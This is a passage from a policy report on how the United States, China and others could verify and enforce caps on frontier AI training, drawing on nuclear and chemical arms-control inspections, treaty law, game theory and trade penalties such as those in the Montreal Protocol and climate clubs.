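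False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than cost. A computer fault or a stray cosmic ray can cause a mismatch even when nobody has cheated. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one such error per million would produce at least one alarm a day. If the parties treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they got used to blaming faults, a cheat could use the same excuse. They would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, if necessary, a temporary pause of the cluster.

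The parties might also want to test a declared model for dangerous abilities without seeing its weights. Some AI chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let an approved program run on encrypted data and release only the result. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, in which the participants could inspect the testing code in advance. Using a program that keeps only the result avoids the risk that a human inspector will remember more than the agreement allows.

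But an ordinary commercial chip may not withstand a government's best hackers. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 weaknesses in 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and its rival AMD. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, so no software update can fix them, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Even a secure test would have the limits of today's evaluations, which can miss dangerous abilities.

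### Looking for undeclared sites

None of these checks would find an undeclared data centre. The registry would help, since a secret site would still need chips. Otherwise the best sources are the people involved, and large AI projects involve many. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably omit most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

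A programme could give potential whistleblowers regular private meetings with the checkers, anonymity and a financial reward. Interviews could also expose a violation if staff gave inconsistent accounts, and limiting the interviews to agreed questions would protect other secrets. Intelligence agencies would look for evidence with or without the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself.

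It is hard to say how reliably employees would expose a secret project. A government could limit the project to a few vetted people, and few employees would report their own country's military programme to a rival if they risked prison. The number of people who know about a project may also fall as AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect projects to still need some managers, builders and maintenance workers, but a few dozen loyal people can keep a secret much better than a thousand.

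### What is ready, and what 2026 added

Baker and colleagues group the verification methods into six layers. In theory, any one layer could be enough to verify an agreement if it were complete, and using several would give the parties a backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it does | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Partly available, but probably too weak against a hostile state |
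| Network taps | Devices examine the data passing between chips | Prototypes exist; the strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power and other readings support the audit and the repeated work | Methods incomplete; a precise system might need millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations deliberately | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
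| Interviews | Staff reveal violations through their answers | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence independently | In use already; hard for third parties to confirm |

The methods that could start now depend on human behaviour, and the ones that might give stronger proof need more research. Satellite images can show inspectors where to look, but they do not count as a layer because they cannot complete any of the four steps alone.

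Several open problems concern deliberate deception. Researchers need tests that detect data or code designed to make falsely declared work look genuine when someone reruns part of it. They also need a way to show that recorded traffic came only from the declared work. Other open problems concern manufacturing, such as making tamper-proof cases for servers and checking that a finished chip matches its published design. Two funding announcements for such hardware in 2024 and 2025 totalled at most $14 million, about the price of 470 H100 chips.

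Engineers made some progress on taps in 2026. In Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a single server fingerprinted traffic on a 400-gigabit-per-second link as fast as it arrived when the packets were a realistic size, but fell behind with the smallest packets. The newest links in AI data centres are up to four times faster, and a server on every link would take up a lot of space. In April, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specified a gateway that would stop taps from leaking information in hidden ways. A demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

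Researchers are also beginning to organise their own testing. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes a site where experts would try to defeat combinations of verification tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published in November by American, Chinese and other researchers, examines the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries. But neither the prototype data cap nor Amodo's test involved rival governments or nearly as many chips as an agreement would cover.

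*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an earlier judgement by Baker that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to levels "successfully managed in nuclear arms control". Both estimates seem plausible for large, declared data centres. The nuclear comparison becomes less reassuring over time because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

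### What remains hard to see

Better algorithms are the hardest kind of progress to observe, because an important improvement may need only a few researchers and modest experiments, and may fit in a short file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking limits on such research, but listing them doesn't show that they would work. Monitoring what scientists think about and discuss would also be much more intrusive than counting chips.

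This progress also makes small sites more important. If it cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, then after two years 290 of the chips assumed above, drawing about 0.4 megawatts, could match the result of today's 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Satellites would not be able to distinguish such a site from ordinary commercial buildings. Baker and colleagues accept that checks on compute probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the technology spreads. An agreement could delay that spread further by also limiting chip production, at a much higher cost to the industry.

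A limit on training doesn't affect models that already exist, and running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training did. Power readings wouldn't reveal this, because the difference would fall within their margin of error, and so few people need to be involved that interviews might not reveal it either. Network taps or security features in the chips might detect it, but only on hardware the checkers knew about. Cankaya considers secretly using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, because the model itself is legal and only its inputs and outputs reveal its purpose.

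AI in weapons and other mobile devices is even harder to check, for political reasons. Checking detailed rules for these devices would require armies to let outsiders examine sensitive equipment, and *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe resistance. Two rivals could therefore check a cap on large training runs long before they could check a promise about how their armed forces use existing models.

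## Should rivals inspect each other or rely on an international inspectorate?

Better instruments can reduce uncertainty about a rival's data centres, but governments still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept and whom to let in to reduce it. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle this in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed some inspections on the ground. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about tolerable risk, not seismologists' estimates, and every extra inspection was also an extra chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only ones that needed inspectors.

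A US–Chinese agreement on AI would also have to settle who employs the inspectors. Under reciprocal verification, each side sends its own, while an international inspectorate has a permanent staff that checks every party. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) warns that people who apply nuclear history to AI often use the two interchangeably, although they serve different purposes. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control inspections let the parties judge whether each has kept a specific agreement. Many agreements have neither. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found no oversight for 40% of the weapons they regulated.

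### Rivals watching each other

The SALT I accords of 1972, the first to limit American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, did not provide for inspectors. Each side used its own satellites and other equipment, which treaties call "national technical means," to count the other's missile silos and submarines. The accords forbade both sides to interfere with this surveillance or deliberately conceal weapons.

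Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. All ten of the non-interference clauses they found were in two-party treaties, and they think one in a multilateral AI treaty would be new, but the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 signatories, also contained one. For AI, such a clause would be an easy first step. It would forbid the parties to hide data centres or power lines from satellites, but would not require them to admit foreign officials.

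The INF Treaty of 1987 went much further. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice visits to other sites over that period, with the annual limit falling from 20 to 10. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, Votkinsk made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage matched that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart with physical measurements, such as X-ray images of the railway cars leaving the factory, but they have no comparable instrument for telling a permitted AI model from a forbidden one.

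New START, in force from February 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Its predecessor, START I, had allowed 28, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that each of the ten base inspections covered what had previously taken two, which made the 18 equivalent to 28 under START I. The Center also notes that the inspections covered 35 sites in Russia instead of 70 across the former Soviet Union, so the yearly number of START I-equivalent inspections per site doubled from 0.4 to 0.8.

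When Russia declared an inspection under New START, the United States would declare one about a day later, according to Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, in a report by Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2019 the two countries had carried out 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications about their weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*.

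The inspections then stopped for reasons that had little to do with missiles. Both countries paused them in March 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, complaining that Western sanctions kept its inspectors from travelling. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its notifications. Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* that when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so did the last binding arrangement for transparency about the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

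### Inspectors who work for everyone

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare these declarations with what they find. They leave cameras and seals in place to cover the time between visits. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

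International inspection has worked best where a government gave inspectors something to measure. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of North Korean samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. But inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme because they mostly visited declared sites. The Additional Protocol lets them visit other places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

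Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report to a board of 35 governments, which votes on whether a country is in breach. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards duties by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among the three against. A government that distrusts the majority can dismiss the verdict as political, but it still has to deal with a technical report that did not come from its rival.

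The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 100 inspectors. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Each member state also has a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and works with the inspectors. An AI inspectorate would need national authorities too. The OPCW wants AI developers to help it understand how their models could assist chemical weapons makers. However, Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering* notes that the OPCW cannot compel a company in San Francisco to hand over its test results.

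The convention protects secrets through managed access, in which the inspected state negotiates what inspectors may see but must still address their concern. The state can cover equipment, log off computers, restrict the analysis of samples or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. In a data centre, inspectors might count chips in randomly chosen halls without seeing any screens.

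Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. Three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request within 12 hours. Otherwise the inspected state must give the team access within 108 hours after the team arrives in the country. Under an AI agreement, 108 hours would be long enough to delete a model, though probably not to remove tens of thousands of chips unseen.

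No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection. An accuser risks a diplomatic quarrel and retaliation, as well as embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states hesitate to accuse a country backed by a great power. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can tell how much because it has never been used.

International staff can also spy. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used the UN commission disarming Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The commission depended on member states for experts and equipment, as an AI inspectorate would.

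### How Argentina and Brazil combined the two

Argentina and Brazil, which had both pursued sensitive nuclear technology under military rule, agreed in November 1990 to inspect each other. In July 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to run the inspections. Brazilians inspect Argentine plants, and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones. The inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear organisations and work for ABACC only during missions, which keeps the permanent staff small. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records 108 inspections, a pool of 100 inspectors and no evidence that either country had broken its commitments.

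Mutual inspection satisfied Argentina and Brazil, but not necessarily anyone else. Dias (2024) explains that they brought in the IAEA to show other countries that their nuclear programmes were peaceful. Under a four-party agreement, signed in December 1991 and in force since March 1994, the IAEA inspects alongside their joint agency, ABACC, but reaches its own conclusions. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has accepted this arrangement since 2011 as politically equivalent to the Additional Protocol, which both countries had resisted.

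The arrangement also survived a dispute over secrecy in 2004, when Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design from the IAEA. Brazil and the IAEA agreed on partial access, which let inspectors track the uranium without fully seeing the centrifuges. ABACC remains active and hosted the 24th meeting of the four parties' liaison committee in Rio de Janeiro on 3 November 2026.

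Argentina and Brazil were easier partners than the United States and China would be. Neither had nuclear weapons or expected a war with the other, and both had elected civilian governments that wanted to end an expensive rivalry. ABACC is good evidence that mutual inspections can work alongside an outside body, but weak evidence that this arrangement would survive a race for military advantage.

| | Reciprocal verification | International inspectorate | ABACC with the IAEA |
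| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose staff enter | The rival's officials | Staff of many nationalities | The neighbour's inspectors, alongside the IAEA's |
| Who sees the evidence | The two governments | The inspectorate, which gives members its findings | Both agencies |
| Who declares a breach | Each government for itself | A council of member states, by vote | Either government, or the IAEA's board |
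| What other states learn | What the two choose to publish | A regular conclusion about each member | The IAEA's conclusion |
| Cost | Low for two parties, but rises steeply with more | A permanent staff and budget, which members share | A small secretariat with borrowed inspectors, plus the IAEA |
| Risk of spying | The rival learns secrets directly, but on equal terms | More nationalities may learn them, and staff may inform their own governments | Both risks, though managed access limits them |

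### What two parties cannot give

Reciprocal verification gives other countries little assurance. If Washington and Beijing each declared that the other was complying, India or Brazil would have to believe them or rely on its own intelligence. The two governments might also agree to overlook a breach that suited both, such as a larger training run on each side. A model that escaped control would endanger other countries too, so they have a good claim to know more than the inspecting governments choose to announce.

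Two rivals inspecting each other also have no third party to settle their disputes. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States said the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. They argued for six years, partly in a joint commission that could act only if both agreed, until the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Under New START, Russia complained that it could not confirm that some converted American launchers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States replied that the treaty did not require irreversible conversion. The treaty's consultative commission also worked by consensus, so it could discuss the complaint indefinitely.

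Six years would be far too long for AI, because a government that suspected a forbidden training run would have to respond within weeks, before anyone had settled the facts.

The parties could get much of the benefit of an inspectorate without letting it pass judgement. The organisation preparing for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty operates a worldwide network designed to have 337 facilities, including seismic stations. Every member state can receive the data and the organisation's technical analysis, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about a suspicious event to governments. An AI body could give all parties the same chip counts and records of mismatches. Governments would give up little sovereignty, and one that denied a violation would have to dispute evidence that all the parties held.

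### Cost and expertise

Two parties that inspect each other need two sets of inspections, one in each direction. If n parties all inspect one another, they need n(n − 1), which is 20 for five parties and 380 for 20. In the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors for 95% of mechanisms, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors for 47.4% and relied on states checking each other for the rest. Mutual inspection can work for AI as long as only a few countries have large data centres.

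Staffing would be a problem under either system. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than an eighth of the price of the chips for the 100-day training run described earlier. Governments could afford that, but it would be harder to find people who understood frontier training and would not take what they learned to their next employer. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which spreads posts among countries but loses experienced people. In AI, such a limit would also send inspectors back to the industry. Borrowing specialists from national AI safety institutes, as ABACC borrows nuclear inspectors, would ease the shortage, although their loyalty to their own governments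 would be more obvious.

### Who should inspect AI

Daley describes a bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow some monitoring, but would not cap the runs. Companies would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive only a narrow part of those records, compare it with the chip inventory and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach. This joint institution could standardise the evidence, but its two members might still deadlock over what the evidence meant.

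Daley's main worry is a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand tougher checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that finds a forbidden run in the records can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Neutral inspectors would not break the loop, since "trust the inspector" is, in Daley's words, "not a security architecture". The inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. That condition is persuasive, but nobody has shown that a system for monitoring frontier AI can meet it against a hostile state.

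Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Daley is less confident, because a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly contend that states can constrain AI development and deployment in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Independent audits are closer to an inspectorate than to the INF model of mutual inspection, since a Chinese official in an American laboratory would not be independent. But the auditors could work for a national regulator, a joint US–Chinese body or an international one, and a rival would probably trust only the last two.

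Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new multilateral inspectorate that would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services. Anomalies in computing would automatically trigger challenge inspections, so no government would have to make an accusation. This would fix the main defect of the OPCW's procedure, but it would intrude heavily on sovereignty, because a faulty sensor could send foreign inspectors into a military data centre. Automatic requests for an explanation would be easier to accept. If the answer was inadequate, governments would then decide whether inspectors should enter.

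The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability, so the arms control method of counting and capping weapons does not suit it. This objection is much stronger against inspecting how armies use AI than against capping large training runs.

For a first cap between the United States and China, reciprocal verification is the better choice. Between them, they could check most of the world's large AI clusters, and neither would have to let third countries vote on whether it had cheated. They could also start sooner. INF inspections began a month after the treaty took effect, whereas the chemical inspectorate needed four years of preparation. But reciprocal verification works only if both sides have comparable sites to open and the rule is specific enough that they rarely disagree about the evidence. It would also be vulnerable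 to a crisis over Taiwan, as New START inspections were to the war in Ukraine.

An international inspectorate is the better choice once large data centres spread to many countries, or when states without frontier AI give something up in return for restraint by the two leading states. States without frontier AI could not inspect American laboratories themselves and would need findings from a body other than the two leading states. An inspectorate also suits simple physical checks at declared civilian sites, where inspectors would have little to steal. Under an inspectorate, a quarrel between two members would not by itself end inspections for the rest.

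The ABACC arrangement offers a way to move from reciprocal inspections to an international inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors could begin with each other's civilian data centres, and a small international team could later join them and publish only its conclusion. MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence, as described in its *Summary* (2026), also starts with the United States and China and lets others join later, but it leaves verification with members of the Executive Council, so newcomers would still depend on the founders. Inspections of military sites would probably have to stay reciprocal for much longer, if they were allowed at all.

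The two governments could find out how much an inspection reveals before they sign an agreement. In 1988 American and Soviet teams each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 their governments ratified a treaty, signed in 1974, that limited underground tests. For AI, each side could let the other's engineers inspect one small data centre running an unimportant model, then ask its own experts what secrets the visitors could have learned.

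## What deters cheating when no authority stands above the parties?

If inspectors find that a country has secretly trained a model above the agreed limit, there is no supranational body to order it to stop. The other parties therefore have to ensure that a country gains nothing by cheating. They can threaten to stop complying too, or to penalise the cheating country in another area, such as trade.

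### When reciprocity works

Game theorists use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study the threat to stop complying. In it, two states choose whether to keep an agreement. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. If they play only once, neither has a reason to comply. If they play every month, a state must weigh what it gains by cheating now against the cooperation it would lose later.

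Let T be what a state receives in each period if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, and P if both cheat, where T > R > P. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. Assume that both states comply until one notices a breach, after which neither complies again.

A state that always complies receives R in every period, which is worth

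R + dR + d^2 R + ... = R / (1 - d).

If its rival takes k periods to notice a breach, a cheat receives T for k periods and P in every later period. That is worth

[T(1 - d^k) + P d^k] / (1 - d).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 - d^k) + P d^k, which rearranges to

d^k ≥ (T - R) / (T - P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The table shows how large d must be in this case and when the payoff from cheating rises to T = 20.

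| Prize for cheating | Rival notices after 1 period | After 4 periods | After 12 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| T = 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Fast detection therefore helps a great deal, and a bigger prize makes compliance harder to sustain. If a period is a month, impatience alone may not keep d below 0.97, since few governments care much less about next month than about this one. But d also depends on the chance that the agreement will still exist next month. A government that sees a 5% monthly chance of the agreement collapsing for other reasons has a d of at most 0.95, which is too low when the prize is 20 and detection takes four months.

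The delay k also includes the time the other parties spend arguing about the evidence and deciding what to do. The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lasted six years. With a delay that long, deterring cheating for even the smaller prize would require a monthly d of about 0.99.

Reciprocity cannot deter cheating that gains a decisive lead before the other parties respond. The formula assumes that a cheat's payoff falls to P once its rival responds. If the cheat's lead is already large enough for it to ignore the response, it keeps receiving T, and no value of d makes compliance worthwhile. The other parties must therefore respond within the cheat's breakout time, which is the time it needs to gain such a lead. A cap might hold while breaking it for a few months brings only commercial gains, then fail when a government comes to believe it could gain a decisive advantage.

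Permanent punishment is also a bad rule when alarms can be false. If false accusations arose in 2% of months, this rule would end the agreement after about four years on average, even if nobody cheated. A temporary suspension would let the agreement resume after a false alarm. With T = 5, a four-month delay and d = 0.95, a six-month suspension, during which no party complies, would deter a single breach, but if T were 20 instead, no suspension would be long enough.

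Deterrence also depends on the number of parties. Nordhaus (2015) explains in *Climate Clubs* that in a large group, stopping cooperation to punish one cheater also hurts those doing the punishing. In his simplest model of climate agreements, with identical countries and no outside penalties, stable groups have only two or three members. That is far too few for cutting emissions, but it would be less of a problem for frontier AI, since the United States and China have most of the largest computing clusters.

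### Suspending a treaty after a breach

International law allows reciprocity of this kind. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how treaties operate, allows a state to suspend a treaty in response to a material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a legal right to, or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A secret training run far above a cap would qualify, but declaring a few chips late probably would not.

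If one state cheats on a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or terminate all or part of it. In a larger treaty, the other parties normally have to agree unanimously to suspend it for everyone or expel the cheat. A party specially affected by the cheating may suspend the treaty on its own, but only between itself and the cheat. That would be little use with a training cap, because a state cannot exceed the cap towards one country and respect it towards the rest.

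Article 60 makes an exception for treaties in which one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the others. Any of them may then suspend its own duties entirely. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, gives disarmament treaties as an example in *State responsibility* (2001), and a cap on frontier training would very likely count too. The exception protects each party from being the only one to keep its promise, but it could also allow 20 countries to exceed the cap because one other country breached it.

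Under the convention, a state that knows of a breach and appears to accept it, perhaps by keeping quiet to protect a spy, may lose the right to suspend the treaty over that breach. A state must also give three months' notice before suspending, except in cases of special urgency. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. A treaty's own rules on breaches override Article 60, so negotiators could set shorter deadlines and require a first response milder than full suspension.

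### Why matching a breach is a poor penalty

Suppose the parties capped training because a run above the cap might produce a system nobody can control. If each forbidden run had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, a rival that responded to one forbidden run with its own would raise the total risk to almost 10%. Every country would share that risk, including those that had kept their promises.

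In the formula, a worse outcome from mutual cheating makes the threat look stronger. If P falls from 1 to -15 while T stays at 5, the weight needed with a four-month delay drops from 0.84 to 0.56. But a threat deters only if the cheater expects the victim to carry it out. If the victim thought two dangerous projects were worse than one, it would do better to keep complying, and a cheater that expected this would not be deterred. The victim would cheat too if it feared falling behind more than it feared an accident, and the agreement would then fail to prevent the danger it was meant to address.

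The law does not require states to respond in kind. The International Law Commission (2001) rejected such a requirement partly because it would "place a premium on outrages" that the victim should not commit in return. *State responsibility* adds that suspending a treaty may do little for the victim, which may mainly want the other state to stop.

An AI agreement could let injured parties suspend only the duties that are less dangerous to suspend. They might stop sharing safety research with the cheat, or connect chips and gather data for a large training run without starting it. These preparations would reduce the cheat's head start at little immediate risk. They would also bring a race closer, so the treaty would need to specify when they must end.

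### Countermeasures and their limits

A victim can also apply pressure outside the treaty. It can take a countermeasure, which is an act that would normally break its own obligations but is legally excused because the other state broke its obligations first. Suspending an aviation agreement is one example. Merely unfriendly conduct, such as refusing to sell a country chips when no treaty obliges the seller to supply them, breaks no obligation and needs no excuse.

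Under the commission's rules, countermeasures must aim to end the breach or obtain reparation, not to punish. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and they may target only the state responsible. They should be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The victim must first demand compliance, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps, such as freezing assets, without waiting. The ban on force means the military strikes threatened in MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would need a different legal basis.

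Two cases show how judges apply the test of proportionality. In 1978 France stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by ordering a halt to Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the American response, even though it cost the French more than France's action had cost the Americans, because an important principle was at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled against Czechoslovakia for diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. Hungary had broken the agreement, but the diversion deprived it of its fair share of a common resource.

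A state that takes countermeasures after misreading the evidence breaks the law itself. So a careful government might hesitate for months over ambiguous data from power meters or network taps, and the cheating state would gain more with each month of delay.

If the breach radically changed every party's position, each would count as injured and could take countermeasures. Brazil could then lawfully act against the United States over a forbidden training run, but it has far less leverage than China does. The commission acknowledges that inequality between states makes countermeasures easier to abuse.

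### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is a well-known example of a treaty with trade penalties. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) says such rules are meant to encourage countries to join and to stop non-members benefiting from restraint they do not share. According to *Article 4*, the amended text published by the UN Environment Programme, members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these products from non-members. They also had to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making and using the chemicals.

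The penalty depended on conduct as well as membership. The parties could exempt a non-member that proved it was following the same limits. A member that refused limits on a newly added chemical counted as a non-member for trade in that chemical. An AI treaty could use the same rule to pressure states that joined the main convention but refused an important protocol.

By 2000 the protocol had 170 parties (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*), and every UN member has since joined. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed. South Korea, which exported goods containing the chemicals, is often cited as a country that joined to protect its markets. But developing countries also got extra time and money to change their factories, and companies were already selling substitutes. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the restrictions.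 Some had mainly wanted more members, while others had wanted to stop manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also had to consider restricting goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. The import ban in jurisdictional certification would face the same difficulty with goods designed by AI.

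The trade bans applied to non-members, and the parties treated members that broke the rules more gently. By the mid-1990s, a committee had asked members to explain why they persistently failed to report data in 16 cases. Four did not cooperate, and half of those questioned produced some data at or shortly before the meeting. This gentler treatment suits a poor country that has fallen behind on its reporting, but not a great power that is hiding an AI training run.

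### Climate clubs

Nordhaus tested a more general penalty in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Members of a climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He calls this an external penalty because it works through trade rather than reduced cooperation on climate. Each region joins only if that serves its own economic interests.

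| Minimum carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | Results with penalty tariffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10%, the highest rate tested |

Without a tariff, no region joins at any of the four carbon prices. In one example, with a carbon price of $25 and all other rich countries as members, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, it gains $44.1 billion by joining.

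The results are worse at $100 because deeper cuts cost much more, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. The formula for reciprocity gives a similar result. If the other parties add a trade penalty worth F in every period after they notice a breach, the condition becomes d^k ≥ (T - R) / (T - P + F). With T = 20 and a four-month delay, F would have to be about 7 to deter a state whose d is 0.9. That is more than twice the state's benefit from mutual compliance, so light tariffs might support a shallow AI agreement but probably could not protect a strict cap on frontier training.

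Later studies disagree about how well clubs would work. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a club could achieve 33% to 68% of the ideal reduction in emissions, depending on which large economies start it, and that every country would comply. Taxing imports only for the carbon emitted in making them would achieve 3.4% of that reduction. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club would need a 50% tariff, and that Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran would still stay out.

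Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, drop this assumption and find that the effect of sanctions then depends on how many countries already belong to the club. In a later version of their work, summarised by the Berlin School of Economics, sanctions can damage cooperation unless the club is already large, and they succeed only if both Europe and the United States are members. If the same holds for AI, a club might be able to punish China but not the United States.

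Retaliation between the United States and China is easy to imagine. In April 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%, before both governments lowered them in May.

### Who pays for the punishment?

Most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Nordhaus gives the example that European sanctions on Russian energy companies would probably raise energy prices in Europe. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the punishing to others, as Trager and colleagues recognised in their certification plan.

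Small tariffs are an exception in Nordhaus's model, because a large importer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. He estimates that an extra 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would raise American income by 0.1% and reduce Chinese income by 0.018%. But above a certain rate, tariffs hurt the importer more than they help it. Governments would therefore be most willing to impose mild penalties, which a state pursuing a decisive lead in AI would be most likely to accept rather than comply.

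### Would the World Trade Organization allow it?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from singling out one country's goods for higher tariffs or bans. A member can get permission to retaliate when another ignores a WTO ruling, but that procedure covers only breaches of WTO rules. A government that used such trade restrictions to punish a breach of an AI treaty would have to rely on an exception to WTO rules.

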